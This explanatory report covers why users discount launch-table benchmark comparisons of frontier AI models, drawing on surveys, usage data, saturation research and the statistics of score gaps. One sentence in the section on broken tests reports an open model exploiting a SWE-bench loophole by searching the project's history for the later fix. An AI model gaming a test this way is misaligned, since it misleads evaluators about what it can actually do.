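# Why users discount benchmark comparisons of frontier AI models, and what would make a release evaluation informative

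## What a release comparison is and when it carries information

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. When a company releases a new model, it publishes the model's benchmark scores next to those of other models, and outside testing firms add their own measurements. These release comparisons are the usual public evidence of how a new frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) compares with its competitors. Many experienced users now discount them. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert writes that release reactions based on benchmarks "barely matter at the frontier". The leading models often score within a point or two of each other, and readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the models are equally good or the benchmark has lost its discrimination,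 meaning its ability to separate models that differ.

### From an answer to a score

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that a short program can score. The testing company Vals AI explains in *GPQA Diamond* that it gives the model a question with four options and asks it to reason, then finish with "The correct answer is" and a letter. The program searches the reply for that phrase and compares the letter with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct letters, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. A model that picks the right option but words its last line differently may get no credit. According to Lambert, formatting mismatches alone can take a score from 60% to near zero.

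Newer benchmarks use tasks that can't be answered with a single letter. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model gets a computer's command line and a job to finish, and automatic tests pass or fail the result. On FrontierCode 2.0, the model changes the code of real open-source projects. Automatic tests and a second language model judge the change, and one failed blocking check reduces the task's score to zero. Both benchmarks are small. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 132 for FrontierCode 2.0, with three attempts at each. The model also works inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, time limits and retry rules, so the score depends on both the model and the harness.

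### The launch table

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, contains a typical launch table. It has forty rows, with the new model in the first column and five others beside it: OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many cells are empty. Gemini has a score in eight rows, and thirteen rows have scores only for OpenAI's models. According to the notes underneath, each score is the highest that the model reached at any effort setting (the amount of computation it may use to reason before it answers), and on the coding test FrontierCode OpenAI gave its own model an extra paragraph of instructions about clean code.

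Most people read such a table as a list of distances from a reference model, which may be a rival, a predecessor or some fixed baseline. Companies write their announcements the same way. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) also includes OpenAI's caveat that the Fable figure leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a gain of 5 points over GPT-6 Astra on the firm's own combined index, where the new model still ranked behind Fable 5.2.

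Comparison websites use an even simpler format. LLM Stats's *Model Comparison* lists whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored "higher". The wins it lists include 100.0% against 99.8% on a mathematics contest and 80.8% against 80.0% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

A launch announcement can present a model's achievements without comparing them to those of other models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with several, including two solved problems in black hole physics and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are impressive and much easier to picture than a percentage, but without a reference model, readers don't learn whether a rival would have managed the same.

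### MMLU and GPQA, from hard to nearly solved

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and university subjects, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021. GPT-3, then the best-known large language model, got fewer than half of the questions right. One question asks for US GDP per person in 1850 at 2011 prices. Lambert calls this "Internet trivia more than intelligence", though he grants that the test tracked the knowledge models picked up in their first stage of training. MMLU now gets little attention, and none of the forty rows in OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra is an MMLU score. The closest recent figures are for MMMLU, a multilingual version. LLM Stats lists scores of 91.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.6% for GPT-5.2, both now several releases old. Artificial Analysis has moved MMLU-Pro, a harder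 successor to MMLU, to its list of legacy evaluations.

GPQA, the "Google-proof" test that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, was meant to be much harder. Its Diamond subset keeps only questions that expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts got right. In Vals AI's results, GPT-3.5 scores 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 50%, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 92%. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scores 95.45%, or 189 questions out of 198. On September 1, that was still the highest score, 26 models were above 90%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new releases. OpenAI nevertheless included GPQA Diamond in the GPT-6 Astra table, with a score of 96.0%.

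### What makes a result informative

A result is informative to a reader if it could have come out differently and a different result would have changed what the reader believed or chose. Both conditions depend on the reader. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.0% would have astonished a reader in 2023, but a reader in September 2026 could have guessed it to within two or three points before seeing it.

Suppose an office is hiring a translator and gives two finalists a spelling test written for twelve-year-olds. One scores 50 out of 50 and the other 49. The scores are accurate, but nobody would hire based on them, because any competent translator scores at least 48 and the missing point may be a slip of the pen. A score of 30 would have mattered a lot, but nobody expected one.

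The GPQA row works in much the same way. Five of the models in OpenAI's table also have a score from Vals AI on the same 198 questions:

| Model | GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's table | GPQA Diamond, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 94.44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 95.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 93.43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 93.43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 93.18% |

For every model the two figures lie within a point of each other. That fits an earlier check by Epoch AI, a research group that re-ran GPQA on frontier models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most developers' own scores agreed closely with its results. So there is little reason to suspect the numbers of being false. The order is another matter. In OpenAI's table Gemini 3.8 Flash beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.7 points, and in Vals AI's it loses by 0.8. Either gap amounts to less than two questions. Lambert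 gives a rule of thumb that a gap of about one point between two press releases is noise, and for GPQA he reports a standard deviation of 1.48 points when the same model simply takes the test again. (That figure comes from three runs each of 14 models; noise should shrink somewhat as scores approach 100%, so it may be too pessimistic for the very top.)

Other rows in the same table pass the test easily. On Terminal-Bench Science, where models carry out research tasks at a command line, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% and its predecessor 22.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, below Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. Either result could easily have gone another way, and a scientist choosing a model would have reason to care. Discounting the whole launch table because of its GPQA row would mean ignoring these results too.

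### Saturation, stagnation and two states that resemble them

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated". People use the word loosely, often for any test on which the top scores are close together. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's practical ceiling. If the scores are alike but still far below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated.

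Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest score the test allows. In practice that ceiling is usually below 100%, because most tests contain some questions with a wrong or ambiguous answer key. Lambert says scores usually stop rising at 90 to 95%. Headroom doesn't depend on human performance, and a benchmark can still reliably distinguish two models that both beat human experts. Saturation isn't always bad, since on a valid test it can mean that models have solved the task, as Akhtar and colleagues note.

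Stagnation has more possible explanations. The models may share a limitation, the measurement may be noisy, or the test may be flawed or too coarse to detect the differences. FrontierCode 1.1 may be an example. On its main set of tasks, OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 53.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 53.3%, with nearly half the scale still above them. The case is uncertain because the fifth-best model in the row is six points lower and OpenAI gives no error margins. Scores that cluster in the middle of the scale can also spread out again. On Terminal-Bench Science, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4%, which could have suggested that the test was too hard to separate models. Then Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and GPT-6 Astra 64.6%. GPQA has no room for gains that large, because the best score is only eight questions short of perfect.

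Saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart in practice because testers seldom publish good estimates of the noise or the ceiling. The distinction still matters because a saturated benchmark needs harder tasks, whereas a stagnated one may need only more tasks, more runs or a better generation of models.

A broken test can look saturated when it isn't. Humanity's Last Exam includes a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Lambert points out that chemists expect oganesson to be solid and reactive, and that it exists only as a handful of atoms made in laboratories. A model that rules out oganesson for these reasons is marked wrong. With enough such items, the best models all stall at the same score, and the few questions on which they still differ reward them for matching wrong answers in the key. Tests can also have loopholes. On SWE-bench,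 which asks models to fix real software bugs, one open model searched the project's history for the later fix in 24% of its attempts. Harder tasks don't solve these problems, which require someone to repair the items or close the loophole.

People also use "saturated" to describe a user's own task, rather than a benchmark, when every top model already does the task well enough. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that for most purposes Claude Fable 5.2 "will not be appreciably better" than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and recommends it for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2. Model makers use the same distinction in their marketing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's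 hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work.

These are judgements by reviewers and a seller, none of whom measured how many tasks fall on the easy side. But they describe a situation that no benchmark can fix. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design and finance, the best model scored 12%. With that much headroom, the benchmark could separate models for years without helping someone choose one for their emails. That person would do better to compare price, speed and style.

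### Alike, or no longer distinguishable

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that tests built to last for years saturate within months, and that the top models are converging in performance. Either trend would produce a launch table full of near-ties.

When two models get similar scores, it can be hard to tell whether they are alike or the benchmark fails to show a difference. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10. Flash scores slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, regardless of who runs the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scores 19.1% and Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%, so the models are clearly not alike in general. They may still be equally good at answering graduate science questions, and on DeepSWE, another coding test in OpenAI's table, Flash leads by 73.8% to 67.4%. Whether two models are alike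 therefore depends on the task, and what matters to a buyer is the workload, the mix of tasks they actually give a model.

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether models are alike or a comparison can no longer tell them apart. Users, reviewers and buyers report what they do with release scores. Statistical theory sets a limit on how much one comparison with a reference model can reveal, and a study of sixty benchmarks measures how saturated each one is. Auditors have checked test items individually, while other researchers have re-run the same model under different settings to measure how much its score changes. Combined indexes and head-to-head ratings pool many weak comparisons into a stronger one. Trials compare models on real work instead of benchmarks.

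## What users, reviewers and buyers say and do

### Lambert's post-benchmark argument

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, both aimed at programmers. Lambert, who also writes the newsletter Interconnects, used them side by side for a few days and compared them in *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026). He admits that he "barely looked at the evaluation scores". He noticed that Opus did a bit better on search tests and that Codex used far fewer tokens per answer, but neither difference convinced him that either model was much better.

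Scores meant more to him between roughly 2023 and 2025, when, he writes, companies were still adding basic abilities such as tool use and extended reasoning. When a new model scored higher, people chatting with it could easily notice the improvement, because it was more reliable and could do more kinds of tasks.

Much of Lambert's review is about how the models differ. Earlier Codex models regularly failed at simple version-control tasks, such as starting a new branch of a project, and the new one was much better at them. He could give Opus a vague instruction to tidy up his changes and submit them, while Codex sometimes skipped files or put things in odd places. Codex seemed slightly better at finding bugs, and many of the friends he trusts most preferred it. He based this on a few days of use and other people's reports.

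His readers didn't agree on a winner either. Two who replied on Interconnects preferred different models, so any single ranking would have misled one of them. One wrote that benchmark numbers had "basically become noise" and trusted Claude more for everyday development. The other, who was building features in a codebase of about a million lines, preferred Codex because Claude kept doing more than they had asked.

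Lambert's main example of a misleading launch is Gemini 3 Pro. When Google released it in November 2025, the common reaction was that Google had retaken the lead. About two months later, Lambert called Gemini 3 a "false king" because he saw almost no sign of Google's models among leading coding agents (models that do programming work over many steps). He was judging it on coding, which he considers the most important area. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at large companies, who used Google's models for a wide range of work but noticeably less for coding. Gemini's launch scores may therefore have been accurate, and the mistake was to infer from them that Google led in every area.

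Lambert's example of the opposite is Claude 4, released in May 2025. Its benchmark gains were minor and he was sceptical at first, but a month later he thought the practical gains were large. According to Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, 45% of Anthropic's users were on Claude 4 Sonnet within a month, while the share using Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83% to 16%. Some users may have taken the newest version without noticing any difference.

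### What reviewers test instead

Reviewers of the autumn 2026 models mostly gave them long, open-ended jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes several he gave Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions, but the model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six playable games on the first try. He also told it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, settled on a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects for equipment sellers, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick stopped there, so nobody knows whether the business would have made money.

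A third job was to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and Mollick had to give several rounds of feedback before he liked the result. A benchmark percentage would hardly have revealed that weakness. But in these trials he compared the model with people, not with rival models. For instance, he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had written the business plan.

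The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on its own practical tasks. Its review mentions near-perfect scores on two hard benchmarks, leaves the scientific and security tests to others, and then describes what the model built, including a program that plays a complicated board game and a dozen internal or personal tools, four of which replaced paid subscriptions. The reviewers also calculated that one agent costs about $6 an hour, at 33 tokens per second and $50 per million tokens, though they often ran 20 to 50 agents at once.

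The reviewers say they wrote about Astra because OpenAI was "most generous with trial limits". They also expect their advice on coding with agents to apply to other frontier models of late 2026. Their review is therefore good evidence that this generation of models can do a junior engineer's work, but weak evidence that Astra does it better than its rivals.

Shorter demonstrations spread faster. In *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark*, Mehta (2026) complains that within an hour of Astra's release his feed had filled with the same five "demo-benchmarks", including Minecraft recreated from a single prompt and a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. Such demonstrations are easy to understand, but a company can prepare for the ones everyone expects, and viewers rarely find out how many attempts failed.

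### Four reasons for ignoring a score

People might ignore release scores for several reasons, and each would look different in practice.

| Explanation | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The user's tasks are already done well enough | The user moves to a much weaker and cheaper model, and the work doesn't suffer |
| The gaps are too small to notice | Without knowing which model is which, the user can't tell two close rivals apart but can recognise a much stronger model |
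| The user distrusts the scores | The user ignores a large gap when the maker reports it but acts on the same gap when a trusted tester does |
| Releases come too fast to absorb | The user skips most releases, gains a lot when they finally switch, and pays more attention when releases are further apart |

Users lose little by ignoring benchmark scores if their tasks are easy enough for every model, but those who ignore the scores out of distrust or lack of time may be missing a large difference between models.

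A gap can also be too small for one person to notice and still matter. Suppose one model completes 80% of a person's tasks and another completes 82%. Over fifty tasks, the better model will on average complete one more, and luck can easily hide or reverse that. A company that runs a million such tasks would have 20,000 fewer failures with the better model.

### How developers and companies choose

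The software companies Notion and Vercel and the investment firm Amplify Partners ran the largest recent survey of developers, collecting 1,053 responses between May 16 and June 15, 2026. According to Notion, they asked "What are your top 3 considerations when choosing a model for production?" Accuracy or quality came first with 67%, followed by agentic capability and cost with 53% each. These answers don't show how developers judge quality. When asked how they pick a model for a given task, 44% said they go by the type of task, 26% run several models and compare the outputs, and 11% go by cost.

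Forty percent of them say that cost regularly limits how ambitiously they use AI. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) attributes this to model improvements flattening out while prices rise. But the survey didn't measure improvement, and GPT-6 Astra scored nearly three times as high as its predecessor on Terminal-Bench Science, a gain that is hard to call flat. A developer whose tasks were already easy for earlier models might still notice little improvement.

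In a May 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one technology leader said that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now", so price had become much more important (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*). But the companies surveyed usually still wanted a leading model for highly visible or performance-critical applications, and 37% used five or more models, mainly because different models were better at different things.

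These buyers still read benchmarks. They increasingly used outside rankings to draw up a shortlist, then ran their own trials and asked employees for feedback. A two-point gap doesn't matter for a shortlist, since both models make it, but a thirty-point gap may rule one out. Using both rankings and trials is sensible, and it would be misleading to say simply that these buyers ignore scores.

Many customers may never compare rival companies' models. Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers between June 30 and July 10, 2025, and found that over the previous year 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% hadn't switched models, and only 11% had changed provider. Menlo concludes that people switch for performance, not price. The figures only partly support this, because someone who moves from one Claude model to the next may not have tried anything from OpenAI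 or Google. For that person, the useful comparison in a launch table is between the new model and its predecessor. Menlo's survey from the year before, which Willison (2024) quotes, found more mixed reasons for moving to a new model, most commonly security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%).

Changing models takes work, which makes the pace of releases harder to handle. One executive told Wang and colleagues in 2025 that the company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, with pages of instructions for each agent, so switching would take a lot of engineering time. A commenter on Lambert's review similarly wrote that most companies find something that works and "then never want to touch it". Such a company might not switch even if it believed every number in a launch table.

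Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (state of the art), counts about 20 releases a month from major labs. Gains of three points or more at the top of Artificial Analysis' index come only about every three and a half months, so someone who checks the rankings three or four times a year will miss little. There are around 70 releases for each gain of that size, although many are small or cheap models that were never meant to take the lead.

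There is evidence that users distrust benchmarks, but it is weaker than the headline figures suggest. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical, about "vibe-testing", its term for judging a model informally with one's own prompts. It found that 82% had done this, and that 86% had at some point found a model significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. But anyone who has tried a dozen models can probably remember one such case. Respondents also rated how closely their impressions matched published results, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half chose 5 or 6, fewer than a quarter chose 2 or 3, and nobody chose 1 or 7.

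The respondents complained mainly about what benchmarks leave out. Asked what benchmarks fail to measure well, 61% named fit with their own workflow and 41% named style, tone or personality. A person can trust a coding score and still not learn from it whether the model suits them.

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. Participants distrusted leaderboards (public rankings of models) but used them as a rough guide, and seven of the eight chose models mainly on the recommendation of colleagues and other people they trusted. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. People who have never looked at a ranking aren't discounting it, though the colleagues who advise them may have read it.

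Users have grounds for suspicion. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place to compare models, and that the companies choose which benchmarks to highlight. Auditors have also found grading errors in coding tests. However, none of these surveys tested whether people would act on the same score if it came from a source they trusted.

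### What usage data adds

Usage records avoid some of the problems of asking people. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on data from more than a thousand companies that use its monitoring software. In March 2026, the most common model in that data was still GPT-4o, which was almost two years old. Its GPQA Diamond score was little more than half that of the best model then available, so the gap was large enough to notice. Either GPT-4o was good enough for the work, or replacing it was too much trouble.

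The same companies were quick to try new models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of them in its first month, but 19% still used its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, and 22% still used GPT-4o. More than 70% of the companies used three or more models. There is much less variety within a single application. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines applications on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to about 400 models through one connection. Only 35.8% of these applications used two or more models in the latest month of data, and the median application sent all its tokens to one. Companies seem to add new models for new projects and leave the old ones running where they are. If so, a release can gain many users without anyone comparing it with the model they already had.

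OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* are the best-known public record of which models developers use. They count prompt and answer tokens but exclude requests that customers keep private. Most of this traffic goes to models below the frontier. Tunguz compared the most popular models each week with their scores on Artificial Analysis' index and found that about 84% of tokens went to models scoring more than 10% below the week's best. In the week of August 10, 2026, six models handled about 80% of the tokens in his sample. On average, they had 77% of the frontier score and cost $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5.

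Other counts show a similar pattern. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, followed OpenRouter's daily figures for about six weeks and found that roughly 80% of the volume went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to models priced at $5 or more. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, and two DeepSeek models ranked highest.

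Selland was testing the business scholar Clayton Christensen's idea of overshooting. A market leader overshoots when its product improves beyond what most customers can use, so they stop paying for improvements and choose on price or convenience instead. The OpenRouter figures fit this idea, but they would also fit a market where customers badly want the best model but can't afford to use it for everything.

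Tokens are a poor measure of what people value. A cheap model that sorts millions of customer messages can use far more tokens than an expensive one that designs the system. At Tunguz's prices, a developer who sends 97.5% of tokens to the cheap group and 2.5% to Fable 5 spends about half the money on Fable 5. Rankings by spending also differ from rankings by tokens. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google's models drew more money than Anthropic's on November 30, for the first time that year. OpenRouter's figures exclude what customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, a bias Tunguz acknowledges. He partly makes up for it with data from the payments company Ramp, where Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11% of Anthropic spending a month after launch.

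*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds only a weak relationship between price and use. A 10% lower price went with just 0.5 to 0.7% more usage, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 were very popular at about $2 per million tokens. If customers thought all models were interchangeable, the expensive ones should have almost no users, so these results suggest that many people see a difference worth paying for. Customers may still care about price, because the more expensive models are often better and their quality may make up for the cost.

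### Pleasant models and hard problems

Kan and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in November 2026, think that online opinion is a poor guide to a model's ability. Commentators on Twitter had been criticising GPT-6.2 Astra and praising Gemini 4 Neon, while SemiAnalysis' own benchmark, GDPx, ranked Astra first and Neon sixth. Kan and colleagues think most of these commentators don't work on problems hard enough to push frontier models to their limits, so their impressions mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. Kan and colleagues agree that OpenAI's latest models are "extremely unpleasant" to work with.

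The mechanism is plausible. If two models both complete an easy task, the user can only prefer one for its manner, speed or price. But Kan and colleagues didn't measure how hard the commentators' tasks were, and their evidence that the commentators are wrong comes from a benchmark they built and promote. Mollick and Latent Space did set hard problems. Pleasantness also isn't always easy to separate from ability. Lambert's feeling that he had to "babysit" Codex concerns ability as well as manner, because a model that puts files in the wrong place has made a mistake. Checking for such mistakes takes time, so a buyer could reasonably choose the less capable model if it needs less supervision.

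A fair test would hide the models' names and give the same people both easy and hard tasks, to see whether their preferences change. Itzhak and colleagues ran an experiment fairly close to this with simulated users. They had a language model rewrite short coding problems in the style of a particular kind of user, and had language models judge the answers from that user's point of view. The simulated beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons with the original wording and 77% with the personalised wording. For the simulated advanced programmer, the figure fell from 91% to 58%. Rewriting the problems without personalising them changed little. The experiment can't show what real beginners like, but it suggests that a preference between two models can depend on how the user words the same problem.

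Users almost always know which model they are using and what other people think of it. Most don't check whether a difference appears again when they repeat a prompt. In Itzhak and colleagues' survey, only 39% said they typically re-run the same prompt. Survey respondents also differ from typical users. Itzhak and colleagues recruited volunteers on sites such as X and Reddit, and 92% of them used AI every day. In the Notion survey, the largest group was founders and chief technology officers. Both groups probably notice more about models than occasional users would, and may also give them harder work.

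They are also judging whole products. Lambert compared Claude Code and Codex, the programs in which he used the models, and praised Claude Code for being approachable. The reader who preferred Codex used a different program, OpenCode, with a heavily customised way of planning tasks. The two may have disagreed about the software as much as about the models.

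## How much one comparison with a reference model can tell, in theory

Someone who tries two models on fifty tasks can easily miss a two-point difference between them, and so can someone who runs a 500-task benchmark. Statistical theory shows how large a gap must be before chance is no longer a good explanation. It also explains why a comparison with a fixed reference model becomes less informative as newer models get further ahead of it.

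### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, a score of 80%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats such tasks as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar ones, since readers normally care about the skill and not about those particular tasks. Another draw would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on one draw and the score on the whole pool.

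For tasks that end in a pass or a fail, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Averaging n independent results divides that variance by n, and the standard error (SE) is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 500, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of draws give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true pass rate, so a score of 80% has a margin of about ±3.5 points.

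If two models attempted separate samples of tasks, or a reader knows only their totals, the uncertainty of both scores counts:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For two models near 80%, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points. The gap must therefore reach about 5 points, or 25 tasks, to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Chance would produce a gap that large between equally good models only one time in twenty. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with scores near 95%, the threshold is about 4.3 points. The best score Vals AI recorded there was 4.55 points below 100%, so another model would have to answer almost every question correctly to beat it clearly.

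### Comparing task by task

Two models usually attempt the same tasks, and a paired comparison makes use of that. Tasks that both models pass or both fail cancel out, leaving only the tasks on which they disagree. Say model A passes b tasks that model B fails, and B passes c tasks that A fails. The gap is (b − c)/n. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c). Writing d for the share of tasks on which they disagree:

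SE of the paired difference ≈ √(d / n)

If the two models disagree on 10% of the 500 tasks, there are 50 disagreements. The standard error is about 7 tasks, or 1.4 points, and the threshold falls from 5 points to about 2.8. To reach it, the better model would have to win the disagreements by roughly 32 to 18.

Pairing helps because models tend to fail the same tasks. If the results of two models that each score 80% were independent, they would differ on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of tasks, and the paired formula would again give 2.5 points.

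A disagreement rate of 10% is somewhat optimistic. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score on many benchmarks. For 500 tasks and scores near 80%, that standard error is 1.8 points, which corresponds to disagreement on 16% of tasks and a threshold of 3.5 points. The rule is useful for reading launch tables because companies usually publish totals without the task-by-task results required for a paired analysis.

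SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the "win" that LLM Stats lists for Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.2, 80.8% to 80.0%, is a lead of four tasks. If each score comes from a single run, even comparing the results task by task can't make that lead convincing. Even if the models disagreed on only four tasks and Opus won them all, one or the other of two equally good models would win all four one time in eight.

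Miller gives an invented example in which counting wins leads to the wrong conclusion. A model called Galleon leads its rival Dreadnought by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, but trails by 3.1 points on a coding test with 164 questions and by 2.7 points on a multilingual test. Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, but Galleon's lead on the large mathematics test is the only difference that can be distinguished from noise.

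A gap below the threshold doesn't show that the models are alike either. With a threshold of 2.8 points, an observed lead of 0.8 is compatible with a true lead of 3.6 and with a true deficit of 2. To show that two models are alike, a tester must first decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the observed gap, plus or minus its margin of error, stays within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests and also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. If the limit is 2 points and the models' results differ on 10% of tasks, a tester needs about 960 tasks for even an exact tie to count as evidence that the models are alike.

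### How many tasks a one-point gap needs

Reaching the threshold is partly a matter of luck. If the true gap is exactly 2.8 points, about half of all test runs will show a smaller one. Testers therefore also choose a power, the probability of detecting a real gap of a given size, and 80% is the usual choice. The number of tasks is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the true gap, 0.84 is the extra allowance for 80% power, and V is the variance of the difference on a single task. For two models near 80%, V is about 0.32 with separate samples. In a paired comparison it is roughly the share of disagreements.

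| True gap | Separate samples | Paired, 16% disagreement | Paired, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 | 500 | 310 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 1,400 | 870 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 3,100 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 25,100 | 12,600 | 7,800 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many tasks. In a similar example with partial scores instead of passes and fails, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000, far more than the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

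Asking each question several times can partly make up for a small test. A score is noisy both because the testers picked particular questions and because a model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces only the second source of noise. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest gap that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one attempt per question to 7.5 points with ten. The example uses invented assumptions, but GPQA Diamond also has 198 questions.

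Wang measured both kinds of noise on real benchmarks and found that answer noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models near 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be distinguishable from noise if a tester compares only their totals. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs are therefore often worthwhile, although they are expensive when an agent works for hours on each task.

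Rerunning a model on the same test does not reveal question noise. The standard deviation of 1.48 points that Lambert reports for repeated GPQA runs therefore understates the total uncertainty about a model's performance on science questions in general. Wang criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper for basing its margins of error on run-to-run variation alone. That would be the right measure for someone who cared only about those exact tasks.

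Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, to remove answer noise. At a lower temperature, a model that gets a question right 60% of the time may get it right every time, and one that gets it right 40% of the time may always fail. Variation between answers to the same question then becomes variation between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't remove. The model may also behave differently than it does for its users.

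### When the margins are too narrow

All these formulas treat the tasks as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which puts the same mathematics questions into several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. A coding benchmark that takes many bugs from one project could have the same problem.

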